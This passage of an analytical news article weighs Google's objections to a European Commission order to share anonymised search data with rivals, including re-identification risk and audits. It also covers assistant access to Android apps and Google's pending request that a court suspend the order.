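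Bethell's phrase "search history" is misleading, because the order excludes histories that would show one person's searches over time. Google's objection to the Commission's reliance on contracts is stronger. The Commission accepts that its technical measures leave some risk of identifying people, and uses contracts and audits to reduce that risk further. Google told the Commission that recipients already hold search data on many of the same people, and that nobody could reliably detect a company secretly matching that data with Google's. Audits make this less likely but can't rule it out.

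Google also said in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people under the rules the Commission proposed that month. The Commission revised those rules before adopting the order, so the test doesn't show that the final method fails.

The Android dispute involves a similar trade-off. To book a taxi, an assistant must be able to act inside other apps, where a badly secured one could do damage. The Commission says its measures include safeguards for privacy and the device. Google's own assistant could fail in the same way, so the risk is a reason for strict security rules more than for giving Google's assistant better access.

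Google has asked the court to suspend the search-data order until it decides the case. Its spokesperson told The News International that sharing the data risked serious harm to Europeans' privacy. No ruling on this request appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Google has a stronger case for suspending the data-sharing requirement than it would have for suspending changes to the results page, because it can't easily recover data once another company has it. But the court normally asks whether the applicant itself would suffer irreparable harm, and Google's main argument is about harm to its users. If the court refuses, Google will have to start sharing data in January while the main case continues.
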